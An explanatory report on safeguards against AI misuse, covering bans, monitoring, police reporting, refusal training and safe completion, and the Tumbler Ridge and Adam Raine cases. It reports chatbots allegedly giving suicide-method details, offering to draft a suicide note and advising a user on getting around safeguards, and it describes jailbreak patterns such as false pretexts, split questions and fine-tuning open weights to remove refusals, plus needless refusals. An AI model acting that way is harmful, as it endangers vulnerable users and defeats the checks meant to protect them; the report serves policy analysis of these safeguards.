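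Where the harm comes from can vary widely, as the examples of an image editor and a fraud ring show. All the numbers are invented. The image editor can turn ordinary photos into sexual ones. About 50,000 casual users each make 4 abusive images with it, and 200 determined users each make 500.

Suppose the company relies on bans, and its moderators ban 30% of the accounts in each group, on average after the user has made half the images they otherwise would have. The bans would stop 15% of the images in each group if no one returned. But half of the banned determined users return with new accounts, which halves the reduction in that group. Now suppose the company instead blocks the edit for everyone, and the block works 90% of the time. The casual users then give up, but 60% of the determined users make their images elsewhere.

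| | Casual users | Determined users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images with no safeguard | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Prevented by bans | 30,000 | 7,500 | 37,500 (12.5%) |
| Prevented by blocking the edit | 180,000 | 36,000 | 216,000 (72%) |

Blocking the edit is so much more effective that the developer doesn't need accurate numbers. If every determined user went elsewhere, the block would still prevent 60% of the images. If the original assumption about determined users held but half of the casual users went elsewhere, it would prevent 42%. Bans would prevent slightly less than that even if the moderators found every account, because the bans would still come halfway through.

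The editor also illustrates the risk of subtracting displaced users twice. A perfect block would prevent 240,000 images, because determined users would make the other 60,000 elsewhere. The editor's added harm is those 240,000 images. The real block prevents 90% of them, with no further deduction for displacement, because the 240,000 already excludes images that would be made elsewhere.

Now suppose that a fraud ring has 20 users who each produce 10,000 letters with a chatbot, 200,000 in total. The letters look like ordinary business correspondence, so refusals stop only 5%, or 10,000 letters. Bans stop more because accounts that each write thousands of similar letters stand out. Suppose the developer bans 60% of the accounts after a tenth of their output. That would prevent 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the letters if no one came back. Half of the banned users return, so bans prevent 27%, or 54,000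 letters. Using both safeguards would prevent about 31% if they work independently.

Users intended the harm in both examples, so people who blame users would presumably choose bans in both, and people who blame tools would change the product in both. Each group would be right in only one example. The right safeguard depends on whether the system can recognise the harmful output by itself, and whether the harm comes from many people who each do a little or a few who do a lot.

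Displacement is the hardest figure for developers to find. They can estimate how many banned users return, for instance by comparing payment details, but their logs don't show who has moved to a competitor or an open-weight model. Researchers have measured displacement for guns, but someone who can't get a gun has different alternatives from someone who can't use one image editor. Without good data, a developer can still check, as in the first example, whether any plausible figure would change its choice of safeguard.

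### When a restriction is worth its cost

Both examples leave out how a safeguard affects honest users. A chatbot that refused to write any letters would stop the fraud ring but would be useless to everyone else who wanted one. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a way to weigh this. They divide misuse into stages: someone acquires the capability, uses it to cause harm, and then society responds. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they generally prefer safeguards at the later stages, where a defender knows more of the context. They think restrictions on capabilities are more likely to be warranted when later measures are insufficient, when the potential harm is large, and when a restriction can target misuse without hindering much other use.

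They also express the trade-off as a product of four ratios:

- the number of misuses to the number of legitimate uses
- the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a use
- the share of misuses that the safeguard catches to the share of uses that it catches by mistake
- its effect on a misuse it catches to its effect on a use it catches

The product of these ratios is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the safeguard, ignoring the cost of running it. The last ratio should account for displacement, since catching a fraudster has little effect if he goes straight to another chatbot.

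Suppose the fraud ring writes its 200,000 letters while honest customers write 20 million, and the chatbot's refusals stop 5% of the fraudulent letters and 1% of the honest ones. The chatbot then turns away 200,000 honest letters to stop 10,000 fraudulent ones. That is worthwhile only if the average fraudulent letter does more than 20 times as much harm as the average honest letter does good. If one fraudulent letter in a thousand leads to a $20,000 loss, the average harm is $20 per letter, so refusing is worthwhile only if turning away an honest customer costs less than $1. This might be true, because the customer can write the letter without help, but the fraudster can too, in which case the refusals also prevent less harm.

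Some capabilities are much easier to judge. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the nudification app DeepNude, which has so little legitimate use that making it useless would be a benefit. They also favour restricting drug-discovery models that can design poisons, despite their valuable uses, because an attack could be severe and later defences are weak.

They were more pessimistic about images in general. At the time, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and they expected filters on written requests to block many more harmless images than harmful ones. The image editor above has an easier task because it only has to recognise one kind of edit, but its developer would still need to test the assumed 90% and count the swimwear adverts and medical pictures the editor blocks by mistake.

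Anderljung and Hazell expect motivated criminals to adapt a model for targeted email fraud even if its developer has trained it to refuse. They suggest that companies keep advanced models on their own servers, log suspicious requests and investigate users who repeatedly produce text suited to fraud. A company can tell very little from a single bank notice, but it has good evidence of what a user is doing once the same account has produced ten thousand of them.

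## Acting on users: usage policies, monitoring, bans and reports to police

A developer that wants to stop such an account needs a rule the user has broken, a way to detect the violation, and someone to decide how to respond. OpenAI and its competitors write rules, flag possible violations automatically, have people review them, and then warn or ban users. In rare cases, they also report users to the police.

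### Written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid fraud, threats, weapons development, intimate images of people who have not consented, and attempts to bypass the company's safeguards. They also forbid academic dishonesty and gambling for real money. A customer who automates decisions about housing, jobs or credit must have a human review them. Anthropic's policy of 12 November has a similar structure, with standards for every user and a separate tier for high-risk uses, according to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms.

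Google's policy on prohibited uses, as of December 2024, banned many of the same things but allowed exceptions for education, documentary work, science and art. xAI's January 2025 policy was much shorter and let people use its chatbot, Grok, as they wished, provided they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected Grok's guardrails.

A detailed list of rules tells honest users the limits and gives the company clear grounds for closing an account. It will not stop the man with the fraud letter. He already knows fraud is a crime, so the rules matter to him only if the company enforces them.

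OpenAI used to check some customers before they could do any harm. Until late 2022, developers who built products on its models had to register those products, and for a time they also had to wait for approval. The company then dropped both requirements and said it would monitor for violations. Monitoring is much more practical for a service with a huge number of users, but it usually detects harmful use only after it has begun.

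### From an automatic flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects and responds to violations. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and tools that compare files with the digital fingerprints of known abusive ones. When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.

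On a help page, OpenAI says it typically responds to violations with warnings and blocked replies, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour.

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The increase is hard to interpret because the company may have attracted more abusers or become better at spotting them, and one person who opens a thousand accounts with a script is counted a thousand times. Its grounds for enforcement also include breaches of its commercial terms and use from unsupported countries, which may not involve misuse.

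Few banned users appeal, and few of those succeed. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals (Anthropic, 2025). The rates were similar in the half-years before and after. A low rate of successful appeals doesn't show that the remaining bans were correct, because the company that imposed them also decided the appeals. Users who can open a new account in two minutes also have little reason to appeal, whether or not they deserved the ban.

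OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material and related conduct, which OpenAI sent to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for bans or for reports to police about violence. Reports of child sexual abuse material involve less guesswork because US law requires companies to report it when they find it, and a file that matches the fingerprint of a known abusive image is almost certainly illegal. A plan to shoot people has no equivalent fingerprint, so reviewers have to judge what a user means.

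### How many flagged users are dangerous

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These rates are invented, but they favor the detector. Suppose also that human reviewers then correctly judge 95% of the flagged users in each group.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
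|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 12,000 | 1,199,988,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 11,880 | 1,199,988 | 1% |
| Still under suspicion after review | 11,286 | 59,999 | 16% |

About 99 out of 100 flagged users are harmless, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one person. This is the base-rate problem. There are so many harmless users that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more flags than all the dangerous users do. At ten minutes per case, reviewing these flags would take about 200,000 hours, or a week for 5,000 people. Even after the review, five out of six people still under suspicion would be harmless.

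The company could make the detector stricter about whom it flags. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless users but caught half of the dangerous ones, a third of the flagged users would be dangerous, but the company would miss 6,000 other dangerous users.

How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what the company does next. A 1% chance that someone is dangerous justifies showing them a helpline number, and perhaps having a person read the conversation, but not sending the police to their home.

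### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to ban Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, and whether to report her to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automatic system detected the account and human reviewers then considered both questions. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not report her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

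On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. The company gave the account to the police.

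OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban and the second account, but it is less certain what its staff said to each other. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and management decided not to refer the case to the police.

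People suing OpenAI make the stronger claim that a safety team recommended telling the police and company leaders vetoed it, according to *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (Claims Journal, 2026). They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. The plaintiffs also claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

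Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. Survivors filed 30 more in September (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*), and the government of British Columbia sued later that month. The province claims that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found eight months before the attack and what they could lawfully have done.

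OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involved local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This resembles Reason's system approach, in which a disaster happens only when several defences fail, though OpenAI was arguing about jurisdiction. In November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to warn the police.

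Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist. Under a California precedent, therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The reply may succeed in court, but it doesn't address the reason for the duty, which is partly that therapists hear threats nobody else hears. The same is true of a company whose staff read flagged conversations. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer has only a transcript. Courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI should pay, either in this case or in the lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University.

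The plaintiffs blame the company, but the safeguard they mostly say it should have used is a report to the police, which acts on the user. The chat logs may draw more attention to the product. On 3 December a federal judge ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems.

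The magazine Mother Jones had already reported, partly from unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If any such replies came through her second account, the ban on her first account did not stop the chatbot from helping her.

OpenAI used to look for a credible and imminent plan when deciding whether to report a user. It has since changed its rules to recognise that someone may be about to commit violence without having told the chatbot the target, means or timing, and it now consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

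It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it first asked about the timing. If the criteria changed before the attack, OpenAI already had a closed case on file that met them. Companies that lower a reporting threshold should therefore review old flags, at least those that divided their reviewers. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said OpenAI would do this, but the company did not confirm it to BetaKit for the article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

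### Whether to tell the police

A user banned from a chatbot may still have a gun. If reviewers believe that the user is going to shoot people, only someone outside the company can prevent it, so the case for reporting the user to police is strong when the threat is specific.

Reporting users to the police raises a privacy objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. If they think the police may read their conversations, some will stop confiding, including people whom a calm reply might have steered towards help. Reports can also bypass the courts. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but the police don't need to make a request if the company volunteers the conversation. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed such voluntary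 sharing since 8 July 2026 if the company believes in good faith that it is warranted, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026). The clause covers Anthropic's consumer accounts but not its business ones.

Privacy law can also lead to more scrutiny of the product. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour. The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

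The other objection is that companies will report innocent people. A novelist researching a murder, or someone frightened by their own violent thoughts, may write much the same sentences as someone planning an attack. In the calculation above, a company that reported everyone still under suspicion after review would report 60,000 harmless people to the police. Some would face armed officers at the door, and the dangerous cases would be hard to find among the rest. Real reviewers screen out many more people than this. OpenAI says it investigates a limited subset of cases in depth and reports only those that pose an imminent and credible risk. But outsiders can't check how well this works without knowing how many people the company reports and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

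Both objections are good reasons to keep reports rare, but neither justifies staying silent about a threat that trained reviewers find credible. A company could limit the damage to privacy by sending police only the messages they need to assess the threat. It probably shouldn't set the threshold for reporting alone, because either decision could affect its reputation. Two weeks after the attack, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law. Such a law could define when a company must report a threat and require it to publish the number of reports it makes.

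### Identity checks and vetted users

A ban achieves little if the user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. Identity checks make it harder to return. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked developers for government identification before they can use some of its most advanced models. Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for identification in 2026. Its help page, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, describes checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities.

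An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend to do. Van Rootselaar might well have passed one when she opened her first account. The check would have been more useful when she tried to open the second, because OpenAI could have matched her to the ban. Professional criminals can use stolen documents or pay other people to open accounts, so identity checks probably work better against ordinary users acting on their own. They also require millions of honest people to give a passport or driving licence to a company that could lose it in a data breach.

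A user can also avoid the checks by getting access to the model through a reseller. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists among its main revisions a new rule that resellers must first get OpenAI's approval. Without such an arrangement, the developer may see one very busy customer and know nothing about the people using the model through it.

Under vetted access, a developer withholds a risky capability from the public and gives it to people who can show a legitimate need. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals more help with work that could also serve an attacker. OpenAI's usage policies also allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners, which may apply only to a particular use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for a verification programme with its own eligibility criteria, and for contracts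 that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's legal powers.

This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because the company can examine a much smaller number of applicants and turn away everyone else instead of looking for a few attackers among a billion people. In effect it has brought back the approval process that OpenAI dropped in 2022, but only for the most dangerous uses. The approach depends on the model reliably refusing people who haven't been through the process. It also favours applicants with an employer to vouch for them over, say, a talented student who looks for security flaws at home.

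### Licences without accounts

The developer of an open-weight model may have no user account to close. When Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone could download it and run it on their own computer. Its licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, prohibited uses such as breaking the law, exploiting children and harassing people. Anyone who shared the model or an altered version had to pass on the same restrictions.

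The licence even reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no practical way to do this to a copy on a computer it doesn't control, and it cannot see what people make with that copy. Its main remedy is to sue, which requires it to discover the misuse, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them. In 2024, it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

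Restrictive licences have some effect on businesses that have assets to lose in a lawsuit, and they give hosting sites a reason to delete versions of a model that break their terms. They have much less effect on someone making sexual images of a classmate at home. The incident reports that Li and colleagues studied suggest that many nudification tools come from open models, so any approach that relies on rules for users has a large gap.

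### Signs that user-directed safeguards are failing

A rising number of bans can mean that enforcement is improving or that the same people keep coming back. To tell the difference, a developer can check what share of new accounts belong to users it has already banned. If that share is high, closing accounts faster will achieve little, and the developer should consider changing what the product does for everyone.

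Another warning sign is that the company acts only after the harm. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to romance scams and influence operations, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Those bans may have prevented later scams, but they didn't help people who had already lost money. X's threat to ban people who used Grok to make illegal images had the same limitation, because X could punish users only after they had made an image. Acting late matters less with fraud, where one account may do a little harm every day for months, than with a shooting or an intimate image, where a single act does most of the damage.

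A developer can check for this by reviewing everyone whom the police or journalists have linked to serious harm with its product over the past year. It could find out how many its own systems had flagged beforehand, how long it took to act, and how many returned after a ban. OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack, which would count as a success, but she returned after a ban, which would count as a failure.

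## Training models to refuse

A model can refuse a harmful request when the user makes it, whereas a ban usually comes after the user has got something harmful from the model. Refusals also work equally well if a banned user opens a second account. But a model often has only one conversation to judge from, while a reviewer considering a ban can look at months of activity.

### How developers train refusals

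A language model trained only to predict text will continue a fraud letter as readily as a recipe. Developers teach it to refuse in two later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with good answers, some of which are refusals, and adjust its parameters until it produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which is trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer.

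Ratings are expensive to collect and don't come with reasons, so developers also use written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises answers using a list of principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about its safety policy before answering. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. OpenAI attaches the relevant part of the policy to a request and tells a model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples without the policy text, so the model has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

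Developers can also add filters, which are separate models that check the request before the main model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. They can update a filter without retraining the main model. A filter on answers can detect harmful text directly, whatever story the user told to get it. Neither kind would help much against the fraudulent bank notice, because it reads like a real one.

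### Guessing a purpose from the wording

A model can err by answering a request it should have declined (harmful compliance) or by declining one it should have answered (needless refusal). Testers have to measure both, because a model that refused everything would never make the first mistake. To find needless refusals, they ask harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

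Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that whether a model refuses can depend on how a question is phrased. They asked o3 two versions of a question about setting off a firework compound from a distance, both requesting the same technical figures. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light".

Neither version mentions a bad purpose, and a licensed fireworks technician could have typed either. So o3's refusal depended on a difference in wording that is very weak evidence about the user. A model that behaves this way will mostly stop blunt or careless people, and someone planning an attack has more reason than a technician to choose words carefully.

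### Judging the answer instead of the request

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from the user's request to the model's answer. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, a model refused requests for advice or instructions, as well as requests that closely resembled them. The new policy rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If a user asks how thieves steal cars, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not working instructions. OpenAI calls this approach safe completion.

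The fine-tuning examples teach the model to choose among three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the details that would make it usable for harm, or decline and suggest something else. In reinforcement learning, each answer then gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The invented scores below show which answers this standard rewards when a user asks how thieves steal cars.

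| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same overview with a few details that slightly break the policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A seriously unsafe answer scores poorly however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores almost nothing. But the last row scores higher than the one above it, so the formula can favour a mild violation over a fully compliant answer if the extra details are useful enough. How often that happens depends on how harshly OpenAI scores mild violations.

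OpenAI has come about as close as any large developer to giving up on sorting good users from bad ones, with one exception. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Otherwise, the technician and the attacker get the same limited answer, which leaves the technician without the figures they need. Vetted access for professionals deals with this problem better than any reading of the request could.

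### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was meant to differ only in that one model had learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were real products that also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. A model sorted these into benign, malicious and dual-use (of unclear purpose), and automated graders scored four answers to each.

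GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completion also improved safety on dual-use requests but made little difference on malicious ones, so GPT-5's gain on malicious requests probably comes more from its other improvements than from safe completion. The small effect on malicious requests is roughly what one would expect, since a model trained to refuse already does well when the user's purpose is obvious.

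In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where safe answers improved by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives a bare refusal one point, general safety advice two, and a concrete, appropriate alternative three. The model was mostly giving better refusals, which its training had rewarded.

OpenAI then had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy.

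| | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers saw a much bigger difference in helpfulness than in safety, and Yuan and colleagues treat the safety results of 87% and 90% as a match. Even with the new method, reviewers considered about one answer in ten unsafe. OpenAI chose requests on risky subjects, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary use, but it is far too high for a developer to rely on the model alone.

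The failures also became milder. In the controlled pair, reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model, and they gave it to half as many answers from GPT-5 as from o3. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, automated graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Safe completion did slightly worse than refusal training in one case, on malicious requests about wrongdoing in the controlled pair, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. A reward that tolerates mild violations could produce this pattern. For most kinds of harm, having more minor failures but fewer serious ones seems better, because one answer with working instructions can do more damage than many that are slightly too detailed.

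A company ran these tests of its own method on models from 2025, and it didn't report how often the models refused needlessly. The tests scored answers to requests that users had already written, so they can't show what those users would have tried next.

Later research has not abandoned refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that recent work has found refusal-centred safety training shallow and brittle, and that researchers are moving towards explanations and safer alternatives. But its own method still separates requests a model will answer from those it won't, and tries only to make the response to the latter more constructive.

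### Determined users and altered models

Some users get past refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe a common pattern in which someone gives a respectable reason for asking, such as coursework, and then moves from general discussion to specifics. Judging the answer should make a false reason less useful, because the limit on detail stays the same whatever the user says. It helps less when someone splits a dangerous task into questions that each have a harmless answer. Banning accounts that keep trying makes refusals more effective, as it does other safeguards built into the product.

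Anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can train it further on examples in which it complies, and it will largely stop refusing. They can also run it without the developer's filters. This takes some skill, but once one person has done it, others can download the altered copy. Refusal training is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a model that stays on the company's servers but a weak one once the parameters are released, which is one reason some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from their models altogether.

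### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

According to the parents' account in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam had begun telling the chatbot about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late autumn. From January it gave him detailed information about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. It kept talking to him after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot urged him not to leave it. It also offered to draft a suicide note, and on the night he died it answered a technical question about his preparations.

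The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that automatic flags for self-harm on his account increased tenfold, though the organisation advised the family's lawyers and is not a neutral source. The family also points out that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

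If this is accurate, Adam stated his purpose repeatedly and the software registered it, so guessing it was not the main difficulty. The family blames what happened next on the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, citing its memory for personal details, human-like manner, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They say OpenAI knew these features would endanger vulnerable users and cut safety testing short to release the model in May 2024. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

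In its court reply of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). It argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it other people ignored his cries for help. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing as quoted by Futurism.

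OpenAI also said that Adam had broken its terms of use, deliberately worked around its safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that the company also claimed protection under Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many lawsuits over what other people post.

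Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the family's side, replying to the filing, also alleged that OpenAI had twice changed its written rules for how models handle conversations about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

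Both sides can use the 100 referrals. They are evidence that the training worked in the narrow sense that the model detected danger and named a source of help, but also that it continued the conversation after doing so 100 times. A developer that sees the same warning fail this often should conclude that the user needs a different response. The referrals also make it hard to accept that the use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained the model to respond to suicidal users. The total matters less than how the referrals compare with the harmful replies and what came directly after each referral.

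### What OpenAI argued and what it changed

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This also matters for judging safe completion, because the reward in that method depends on a request and the final answer to it. The results that Yuan and colleagues break down by subject cover wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm, and they don't show how a model behaves after months of conversation with a suicidal teenager.

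In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects signs of distress. The company also said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and apply stricter settings to those who seemed to be under 18. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was testing models on simulated long conversations about mental health. It also promised a feature that would let an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the adult seemed to need support.

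OpenAI blamed the user in court while it changed the product. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can sincerely believe that it did not cause a death and still see a way to prevent another, much as Haddon wanted cars to protect people in crashes that were the driver's fault. The changes also don't prove that the earlier design was defective. Many courts stop juries from treating a later repair as an admission of negligence, partly so that companies will keep making repairs.

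The measures OpenAI chose show that its filing is a poor guide to what it thought would prevent harm. If Adam's breach of the terms had been the real problem, the obvious remedy would have been to enforce them, for instance by closing his account. A ban would have stopped the chatbot from giving him information about methods, at least on that account, but it would also have left a suicidal boy alone with his plans. Most of the measures instead make the model respond better or bring in another person.

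Calling this "misuse" in the filing also put Adam, a vulnerable user the safeguards were supposed to protect, in the same category as a fraudster. When a vulnerable user works around a filter, he breaks the rules, but the workaround is also a sign of how much danger he is in.

Parental controls work only if a parent knows about them, sets them up and responds to alerts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls. His father said the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who see no danger have little reason to look for the controls. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.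 Age estimation and better answers require nothing from parents, so they could help in more homes, although age estimates will sometimes be wrong. One unproven allegation isn't enough to judge how well any of these changes work overall.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* joined the Raine case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the move, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases until a judge was in place to handle them together. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits, and the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

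## Removing a dangerous capability

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a clever request or further training may bring it out. A developer who removes the capability doesn't have to judge requests, because the system can no longer do what the user asks. The developer can leave material out of the training data, remove knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), or withdraw a feature from the product. Honest users also lose the capability, so the harm from removing it depends on how many of them needed it.

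### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data would keep the models ignorant of the subject. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

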